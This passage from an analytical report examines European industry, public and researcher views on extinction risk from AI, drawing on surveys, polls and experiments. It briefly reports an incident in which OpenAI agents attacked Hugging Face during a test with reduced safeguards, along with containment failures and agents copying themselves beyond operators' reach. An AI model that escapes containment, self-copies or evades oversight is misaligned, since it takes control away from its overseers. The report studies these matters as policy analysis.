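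The requests continued during the 2026 Omnibus negotiations. In May, according to Reuters' *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (2026), the chief executives of seven leading technology companies, including ASML, called for fewer and simpler rules and wrote that Europe was "still debating regulation" more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Heise's *Wake-up call from industry* names the heads of Ericsson, SAP and Siemens among those who warned against over-regulation before the talks resumed.

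Most of these requests do not depend on any view about extinction. A manufacturer that took loss of control seriously could still object to filling in two sets of safety documents for the same machine. The 2025 letter is harder to explain this way, because a general pause would have left frontier developers without binding EU duties on loss of control for two more years. Its signatories either thought the delay was safe or gave little thought to the purpose of the model rules.

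### The split of September 2026

In September 2026 the question of human extinction from AI became hard for European technology companies to avoid. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow development of its most capable models.

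Forsdick (2026) reported in *'Our industry sees the risks and is concerned'* that European technology leaders supported a slowdown. But the two main supporters quoted run regional businesses for American companies. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in northern Europe, thought slowing down was important but would work only if governments enforced it across countries. Samer Abu-Ltaif, Microsoft's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, called regulation a prerequisite for responsible innovation, which falls short of asking for a slowdown. He also complained that fear sometimes drives regulators.

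Leaders of companies founded in Europe were mostly dismissive:

- Uljan Sharka, head of the Italian AI company Domyn, called Coxon's warning "ridiculous", according to Digi24's *Avertismentele privind riscul ca inteligența artificială să „ne ucidă pe toți”*. He nonetheless saw the panic as a chance for von der Leyen to explain why the AI Act exists.
- James Wise, a partner at the investment firm Balderton Capital, complained that the debate had turned into one about the Terminator, as Enikos (2026) relays from a report by Politico.
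- Alexandru Voica, head of policy at the British company Synthesia, wanted people to spend more time making existing rules and standards work and less on theoretical risks.
- Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish-American company Legora, dismissed much of the talk about AI hacking as marketing, but said that security came before new features at his own company.

Daniel Hulme, chief AI officer at the advertising group WPP, didn't expect companies and countries ever to agree on a pause. This objection to a pause could be right even if the danger from AI is real.

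The most substantial criticism came from security experts. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry cyberattack in 2017, told Politico that predictions of doom tire people out and get in the way of useful work such as installing security updates. This is a version of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Vincent Strubel, head of France's cybersecurity agency, similarly complained about a new panic every other week.

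Hutchins also rejected the idea that a powerful model had broken free in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said OpenAI knew the model was good at exploiting software flaws and told it to do so in a test with reduced safeguards. He also said the company put too few barriers between the agents and the internet, failed to separate the agents from one another, and did not watch them closely enough to step in.

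His account is a good reason not to treat the attack as proof that AI can overpower its developers. It is much weaker evidence that loss of control is a fantasy, because containment always depends on people, who make mistakes. If a leading developer can fail to contain a model it knows to be good at hacking, the same mistake would matter more with a more capable one. Better barriers and monitoring would help against both dangers, so security experts and people worried about extinction have considerable common ground. Hutchins may be right that alarm delays ordinary security work, but neither he nor the other critics gave an example of a company neglecting its defences because of it.

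### What public statements can hide

The statements of Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, show how a commercial position can shape a view of risk. Ta Nea's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε»* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he called warnings of extreme risk science fiction and mostly a deliberate distraction. He argued that the real danger was that a few American companies could influence how people think and vote. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports that in October he named the concentration of the industry in two or three companies as the main risk. Mistral sells itself mainly as a European alternative to those companies.

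Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports Mensch's charge that the American safety debate had served to hide rivals' negligence. Mensch's position on agents is closer to that of the people he criticises. He said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral supplies its business customers with monitoring for this purpose. He and they still disagree about whether people could always switch an agent off. Mensch thinks people could, because AI is software that runs on physical machines. His argument is convincing as long as the operator knows where the software is running, but much less so if an agent has copied itself to somebody else's servers.

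Mensch accuses American developers of using fear to limit competition, and they could equally accuse him of playing down the danger to avoid rules that would slow Mistral's attempt to catch up. Neither accusation shows who is right about the risk. A July 2026 column in Semafor argues that people like Amodei sincerely believe their warnings, and compares them with the physicists who thought splitting the atom could lead to a terrible weapon while others dismissed the idea. Sincere people can be wrong, but the column argues that sceptical Europeans should at least treat the danger as possible.

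Statements by groups can hide disagreement. A trade association needs wording that all its members can accept, and members worried about loss of control may support a request for simpler rules because they also want those. A signature on an open letter can be equally hard to interpret. Mistral signed the July 2025 letter asking for a pause in the model duties, then committed to the Code of Practice later that month. If one of its models poses systemic risk, the Code requires the company to assess loss of control, regardless of its chief executive's view of that risk.

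## What surveys of executives, citizens and AI researchers show

Anonymous surveys can reveal opinions that executives keep out of public statements, but the answers depend heavily on whether people are asked how much they worry about a risk, how probable they think it is, or how it ranks among their other concerns. For example, a homeowner may put the chance of a serious fire at 1 per cent, worry about it a good deal, and still spend her next €1,000 on a leaking roof. Rank is the closest of these measures to priority, because governments and companies also have to choose what to deal with first, but the most widely quoted figures about AI and extinction are probabilities.

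### Executives worry about incidents and returns

In 2026 IBM surveyed more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. According to IT-Online, eight in ten said that an AI-related incident, such as an agent failure or a data exposure, had reached their board or top management in the past year. Only 40 per cent of those organisations cited a change to their AI governance in response.

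These answers describe what respondents have experienced and done, not how worried they are, how likely they think a risk is or how they rank it against others. IBM came closest to measuring priority when it asked what companies do if they could deploy AI faster than their governance can keep up. Most (56 per cent) press ahead within agreed risk limits, and a third wait until their governance is ready. The figure doesn't distinguish software that sorts invoices, where pressing ahead may be sensible, from agents that can move money, where it may be reckless.

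Loss of control appears in the IBM survey only as an operating problem within a single firm. Looking ahead to 2027, 29 per cent of executives expected to need a way to halt all their AI agents immediately. Only 21 per cent continuously monitor AI risks from suppliers, even though most of these companies depend on models built by others. IBM sells AI governance tools, so it has an interest in finding such gaps.

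In the EU, 41 per cent of executives said they were speeding up investment in governance before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027, and another 35 per cent said their compliance plans were on schedule. So about three-quarters were preparing for rules that mostly address near-term harms. This fits the pattern in company filings, where a risk gets attention once a law attaches a cost to it.

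Expleo, a technology consultancy, surveyed 200 businesspeople in Ireland, Britain, France and Germany in September 2026, when warnings of extinction from AI were widely reported. The Irish Times reports that 56 per cent of Irish business leaders were concerned about cybersecurity risks from AI. One in five said that failing to expand pilot projects had hurt their confidence in the technology. A quarter saw AI as a business risk rather than a benefit, five percentage points more than in August. If Ireland supplied a quarter of the sample, that increase amounts to two or three people. These worries are near-term, but a survey about AI in business gives executives little opportunity to say whether they also worry about existential risk.

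### Citizens see a danger but have not made up their minds

Politico commissioned a blunter poll that month from Public First, which surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Digi24 reports that more than half in every country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would "destroy humanity", and that the share was almost two-thirds in France and Britain. According to Irtafax, a Ukrainian-language news site, an average of 12 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and about 26 per cent called the risk moderate, while between 22 and 33 per cent, depending on the country, saw a very low risk or none.

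The question expresses probability in words, which people interpret differently. "Moderate" could mean 2 per cent to one respondent and 30 per cent to another, so nobody can convert the result into an average estimate.

Public First interviewed people from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and immediately after Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, so some of the alarm may fade. But Americans, at least, were already worried. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

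Public First also asked people to choose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks and continuing it to gain significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, while 31 to 40 per cent wanted to continue. Majorities in several countries would accept falling behind other countries if this made AI safer. Respondents in all six countries also tended to believe that AI researchers who warn of extinction are sincere, whereas some European technology executives dismiss such warnings as marketing.

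By August 2026, the pollster Mandate had surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports that 35 per cent of respondents in continental Europe thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 46 per cent in Britain and 50 per cent in the United States. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 per cent were neutral about AI's merits or said they didn't know.

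The two polls are compatible. In the Mandate survey, 44 per cent of French respondents were neutral or undecided about AI's merits, and in the other poll a few weeks later, almost two-thirds in France saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. The September news may explain part of the difference, but someone can also find AI useful today, be unsure whether it does more good than harm, and think a later version might kill everyone.

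Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, called the Public First results a typical technology panic, in which people have heard frightening stories but have not yet felt the benefits. In every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. Mandate's figures partly support him, because only 37 per cent of Britons and 47 per cent of Americans use a chatbot every week, compared with 65 per cent of Spaniards. But people may also avoid AI because they already distrust it. And good experiences don't necessarily remove the fear. In the YouGov survey, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

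### AI researchers answer differently depending on the question

AI researchers have answered all three kinds of question. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has run them since 2016. For the fourth round, it invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10 per cent responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

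Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team at University College London put an open question to more than 4,000 researchers and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts in late 2025 over three anonymous rounds, in which participants could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

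| Survey | Question, in brief | Measures | Selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | How likely is AI to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | Probability | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | How concerning is each scenario over the next thirty years? | Worry | Substantial or extreme concern: 83% for false information, 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals |
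| Karanam, 2025 | What worries you most about AI? | Rank | 10.6% malicious use, 3.4% existential risk |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Which three risks concern you most over the next five years? | Rank | 26.8% weapons and cyberattacks, 21.6% dangerous capabilities |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | What is the main danger of the next ten years? | Rank | 37.9% malicious use, 28.2% economic and political effects |

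A researcher who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance may still name misinformation as the greater worry. Someone can therefore accurately quote the first row alone to say that researchers see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for humanity, or the third row alone to say that hardly any of them worry about it.

Karanam concludes that most researchers have more immediate concerns than extinction, and the answers support this. But the question asked only for the greatest worry, so researchers who named something else may also worry about extinction. The team also counted "alignment and control", at 4.0 per cent, separately from existential risk. Together the two could account for up to 7.4 per cent of answers, about as many as jobs, which came fourth. "Malicious use" might include bioterrorism as well as voice-cloning fraud.

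### How reliable the probabilities are

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' survey question to AI models. The outcome it quotes, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", is close to the standard definition of existential risk, so it covers more than extinction. In one earlier round of the survey, researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

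The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, but a small shift in opinion could have caused this because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across all versions of the 2024 question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, so the median would have been below 10 if two in every hundred had answered 9 instead of 10. A more informative result is that 26 per cent of respondents gave at least 25 per cent.

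Nine in ten researchers did not respond, so those who did may be unrepresentative. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions took the viewpoint of people who expect doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey. Even if those who dropped out partway were the least concerned, the 2023 median would still have been 5 per cent. These figures do not account for people who, like Dietterich, never started.

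The sample could also be too optimistic. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the sample under-represents researchers at frontier companies, which now publish less in the venues it used. Some of these researchers are very worried. In interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade recruited interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative.

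The incidents of summer 2026 don't seem to have greatly changed researchers' estimates. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten researchers in the Cybernews survey put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or more. That share is smaller than in the AI Impacts survey, even though "catastrophe" is a broader term than extinction or disempowerment. The Cybernews survey had only 103 respondents, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points even if the sample was random.

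The experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 risks, assuming companies and governments take no new precautions. Their average estimate for "dangerous capabilities", such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, was 21.5 per cent. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which is as much as a single bad hurricane can cost, so the 21.5 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. When earlier forecasting tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent.

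The same experts thought that ordinary, cost-effective precautions would greatly reduce the catastrophic risk from dangerous capabilities, to 12 per cent, and roughly halve the risk from AI that pursues unintended goals, to 9 per cent. If they are right, officials can't justify giving these risks low priority by saying that nothing would work. However, the question didn't specify any precautions, so the experts may have imagined quite different ones.

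### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he invited, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own, while others expect advanced AI to develop drives for control and self-preservation. Thirty-five per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which is close to the view of Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch.

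Even so, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone responded to both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. These respondents presumably think the risks deserve some work but less alarm than they get.

Many of the experts knew little about the arguments for existential risk, and 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a basic step in the argument that people could lose control of AI. Those who knew least about such ideas also worried least. Field suggests that teaching the basic concepts would improve communication about safety. Teaching them might also increase concern, but the correlation doesn't establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The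 sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

### How extinction can rank below the cost of living

Dessewffy calls AI a "low-salience but high-intensity issue". In his view, people may have strong opinions about AI when a pollster asks, but they seldom think about it when they choose a party.

Timing could explain part of this. Suppose a woman in Lyon thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is about one chance in 700 each year, while her rent is certain to be due next month. If she expected the same 10 per cent within ten years, the yearly chance would be about one in 95, and ranking it below the rent would be much harder to explain. A survey question about whether AI will "destroy humanity" at some point doesn't distinguish between these two beliefs.

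People may also rank problems by what they think anyone can do about them. The woman in Lyon knows that a government could raise housing benefit, and she would notice the change within months, but she may have no idea what it could do about superintelligence. SmarterArticles describes as striking that people can read a warning of extinction and open a chatbot within the hour. But giving up the chatbot would not make them measurably safer, so using it is weak evidence of whether they believe the warning.

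Experts also distinguish severity from concern. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted ranked overreliance on AI twentieth by severity but eighth among their top concerns. They gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophe, yet three other risks received more votes as a top concern. The method may explain part of the difference, because experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

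Voters who rank extinction risk from AI low don't necessarily oppose precautions against it. The low ranking gives politicians little reason to campaign on the issue, but they can still pass technical rules that few voters notice, as the EU did with the systemic-risk duties. Public opinion is therefore a better explanation for the silence on extinction in election campaigns than for any weakness in the law.

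### Which gap is larger

Dessewffy argues that the real gap in AI governance is between people who want regulation and institutions that have not yet provided it. This is only partly true in the EU, where duties on the most capable models have applied since August 2025. The public and EU institutions are further apart on how fast AI should develop. Nearly half of Germans prefer a pause in AI development, but the EU has spent much of the past year trying to catch up with the United States and China, and its law does not provide for a pause.

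Researchers and executives differ less than they first appear to. Researchers rank malicious use and cyberattacks above uncontrollable AI, and executives also put cybersecurity near the top. Researchers also disagree about slowing down. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent wanted faster progress over the next five years, 34 per cent wanted slower progress, and 29 per cent preferred the current pace. Opinion may have moved by October 2026, since nearly 40 per cent in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow the most advanced models and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. The IBM executives who press ahead were answering a different question, about using AI in their own companies. Delaying that kind of use, such as a hospital's scheduling tool, does not slow frontier research.

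The gap between the public and officials therefore looks larger, although this comes from comparing polls with policies. The only direct comparison is between experts and the public in the United States. The Pew Research Center asked both groups between August and October 2024 how AI would affect the country over the next twenty years, and 56 per cent of AI experts expected the effect to be positive, compared with 17 per cent of adults.

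## What experiments show about attention to catastrophe and to present harms

Experiments on ordinary readers offer little support for many critics' claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Surveys can show that people worry about both extinction and present harms, but not whether one worry crowds out the other. The experiments did not include governments or regulators, who might react differently.

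### What the critics claim

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

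Swoboda and colleagues also cite critics who see a motive behind the talk of extinction. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards it as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that it lets companies look responsible while relieving the pressure on them to fix the harm they already do.

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest academic case that international initiatives, such as Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, gave speculative catastrophes priority over present harms. It reviews 167 papers and sorts the harms it finds into 14 categories, including discrimination, privacy violations and the exploitation of workers and natural resources. It also argues that the communities AI harms most have the least say in decisions about it.

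The review is good evidence that researchers had documented many kinds of harm by 2023. But it doesn't measure how governments divided their time, or whether they would have done more about discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction. Many of the papers were about bias, so alarm about extinction had evidently not stopped academics from studying it. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues don't claim that it had, but they object to what governments chose to discuss.

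### What happens when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts individuals from AI's present harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, so the study included no participants from EU countries.

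In each experiment, one group read five news headlines and opening texts about AI as an existential threat. Another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated one or more of three things: AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

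The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they tested many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
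|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
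| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about existential risk generally thought AI was more capable of causing existential harm, but they did not become consistently less concerned about present harms. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

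The best evidence for the distraction claim is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment had more participants and found a slight rise. Its published figures imply that the true effect on the people it sampled was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so a difference between the experiments may explain the gap. The third had no British participants, and it asked people to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random.

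The article's title therefore slightly overstates the findings. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Participants also did not have to choose between risks. They could give extinction and biased hiring software nine points each, whereas someone with one evening to volunteer or €50 to donate has to decide between causes. Reading five headlines is also much weaker exposure than months of news. Still, the experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that people who start to worry about extinction stop caring about discrimination.

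### Why institutions may behave differently

Suppose a regulator has enough staff to run 120 tests of AI models a year. If it devotes 40 of them to loss of control, only 80 remain for discrimination and everything else, even if its officials care about discrimination as much as before. But if fear of extinction persuades the government to double the testing staff, the regulator can run 240 tests, devote 40 to loss of control and still have 200 for other risks. Whether attention to existential risk displaces other concerns therefore depends partly on whether it brings new money and staff, which surveys of individuals can't measure.

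Swoboda and colleagues looked at public events instead. They split the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into four supposed effects, and asked whether each effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it takes attention from those harms.

| Supposed effect | Their reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
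| Technology executives dominate policy | They have power anyway, and executives in industries such as tobacco usually played dangers down |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Google took its image generator offline in 2024 after biased results, because present harms damage brands |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

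They concluded that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. Their examples show that politicians and companies can keep working on present harms while others warn of extinction. But the examples, like the review by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cannot show what would have happened without the warnings. California might have passed stricter rules on bias, or none. Most of the political examples are also American, and one of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks.

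Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer that pays to remove biased and abusive text from its training data may reduce discrimination, but on some accounts of existential risk this would do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

The Code of Practice's weaker tier for discrimination is the clearest sign in EU policy that attention to catastrophe may have displaced attention to present harms, but the drafters' legal reasons could explain it equally well.

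### What the news covered

News coverage can also influence what institutions discuss, and newspapers have limited space. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that English-language media amplified catastrophic warnings throughout 2023. These warnings did get a lot of coverage that year, but other risks received more over a longer period.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles, and grouped them into six categories. Existential risks ranked fifth, behind risks to society, legal rights, content safety and people's thinking, and ahead of environmental risks.

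The ranking counts against the idea that extinction dominated the news, but it is a limited test. The totals cover almost three years, so they could hide a few months in 2023 when extinction did crowd out other subjects. "Societal risks" is also a much broader category than "existential risks", so it would probably contain more articles anyway. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. English-language outlets are also a poor guide to what most people in France or Poland read.

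Priorities also vary by country and political outlook. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of six countries outside the EU, found that socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage overall. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also wrote most about these risks, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use. Journalists' choices about which AI risks to cover may therefore reflect political interests that have little to do with extinction.

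The tone of coverage did change after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found language presenting something as dangerous in 37.7 per cent of articles before the release and 44.8 per cent afterwards. Explicit warnings became up to three times as common. The measure does not distinguish warnings about fake videos from warnings about extinction, so it cannot show which grew faster. Both could have gained space if coverage of danger grew overall.

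The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* compares AI coverage in three newspapers between June 2020 and September 2023: De Volkskrant in the Netherlands, the New York Times and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. They often presented AI as inevitable but its consequences as uncertain. Readers who are told that nobody can stop a technology may see little point in precautions against either its present harms or a catastrophe, but the comparison did not test whether they reacted this way.

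### Why some risks come to mind more easily

Even if the news gave every risk equal space, people would remember some better than others. Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played people recorded lists of 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. When asked whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

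Many present harms from AI are memorable. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which journalists helped uncover, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. An official who remembers those families may think discrimination is more likely than loss of control, because there is no comparable loss-of-control disaster to remember.

But fiction can also supply examples, and most people have seen a film in which machines try to kill everyone. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about because they are so vivid, but that this does not make superintelligence the greatest risk. Availability could therefore lead people to overestimate existential risk as well as neglect it. It explains the neglect only if officials think of real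 victims more readily than fictional ones.

### Why larger disasters do not always seem worse

People also struggle to respond in proportion to very large numbers, which is called scope neglect. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups offered $80, $78 and $88 on average, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the amount by a tenth.

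Scope neglect may not be the only reason for this result. The survey also stated what share of all the birds would die, and even 200,000 was about 2 per cent. A person who cared about the survival of the species, rather than the individual birds, might reasonably have seen little difference between the death tolls.

Participants in the headline experiments rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same, even though extinction would kill everybody. They may have neglected scope, but a ten-point scale also leaves little room to express the difference. If someone gives mass unemployment a nine, extinction can score only one point more.

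Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) removed the problem of the scale in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked members of the British and American public, and British students, to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. This closely resembles Parfit's comparison of peace and two nuclear wars.

Most participants answered as Parfit had predicted. They wanted to prevent extinction, but in the basic version fewer than a quarter thought the difference between the two catastrophes was the greater one. The result changed with the description:

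- Nearly half thought so when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them.
- More people also did so when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.
- About three-quarters did so when survival would lead to an extremely good future.

Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people usually concentrate on the immediate deaths and think less about the generations that would never exist. This could explain why voters and politicians rarely treat extinction as a category of its own. It is a much weaker explanation for why they would neglect the danger altogether, since a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of humanity would be reason enough to regulate AI. Most precautions against such a catastrophe would also help prevent extinction.

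### Can a text or a story change priorities?

If people neglect existential risk because they have not thought about it, a good explanation might change their minds. Field tried this in his survey of AI experts. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts:

- a summary of the risks by the AI researcher Stuart Russell
- an older warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
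- a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- an ordinary Wired article about misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction.

Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, including one about whether people overstate catastrophic risks. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. It does suggest that a few minutes of reading seldom changes an expert's mind.

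Some experts had specific objections. One complained that the text they had read extrapolated naively from a graph, when trends do not have to continue. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give a common explanation for public indifference, which is that people underestimate exponential growth. If the length of task an AI agent can handle doubles every seven months, an agent that manages one hour today will manage 32 hours in just under three years. Someone who expected a steady gain of one hour every seven months would predict six. But the doubling may stop, so a low forecast could be due to either a mistake in arithmetic or a considered doubt that the trend will continue.

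Trippenbach and colleagues give two further reasons why warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public pressure. People avoid thinking about death, and they see little connection between the subject and their own lives. Drawing on a test of messages on 1,063 people, the researchers conclude that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. One of them works for CFG, the think tank that wanted stricter oversight of frontier models, so this is not an attempt to dismiss catastrophic risk.

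Their argument nearly reverses the distraction claim. Campaigners who want action on catastrophe might do better to begin with present harms, because more people will listen. But they risk winning support for the wrong policy. Someone worried about losing her job may demand retraining or unemployment benefits, neither of which would stop an AI system from evading its overseers.

Personal stories might make a distant danger feel relevant without changing the subject. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two risks unrelated to AI: cuts to science funding and an attack on satellites. Participants first answered questions about their own lives. An AI system then wrote the opening of a story in which, for example, the participant had to wait 14 months for a specialist doctor. Participants continued the story for six or seven minutes, with suggestions from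 the system.

The researchers compared them with people who read an expert-written story on the same issue and people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. A difference of 0.36 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

| Effect of the personal story | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
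|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10, not significant | 0.67 |

Both risks felt much closer to people who had written themselves into a story about them, but support for action rose substantially only for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. For AI, this suggests that stories may do more to change views on an unfamiliar measure, such as outside tests of frontier models, than on whether AI is dangerous. Participants answered immediately after writing, so the effects may fade.

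Participants' complaints point to further problems for stories about extinction. One found the satellite scenario "a bit too doomsday to be believable", although it involved failed card payments and navigation rather than billions of deaths. Others became so absorbed in their own difficulties that they lost sight of the policy. A story about extinction also can't describe the reader's life afterwards, as one about a satellite attack can. Campaigners would probably have to describe a smaller disaster and then persuade people that something worse could follow.

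### What the findings say about officials and executives

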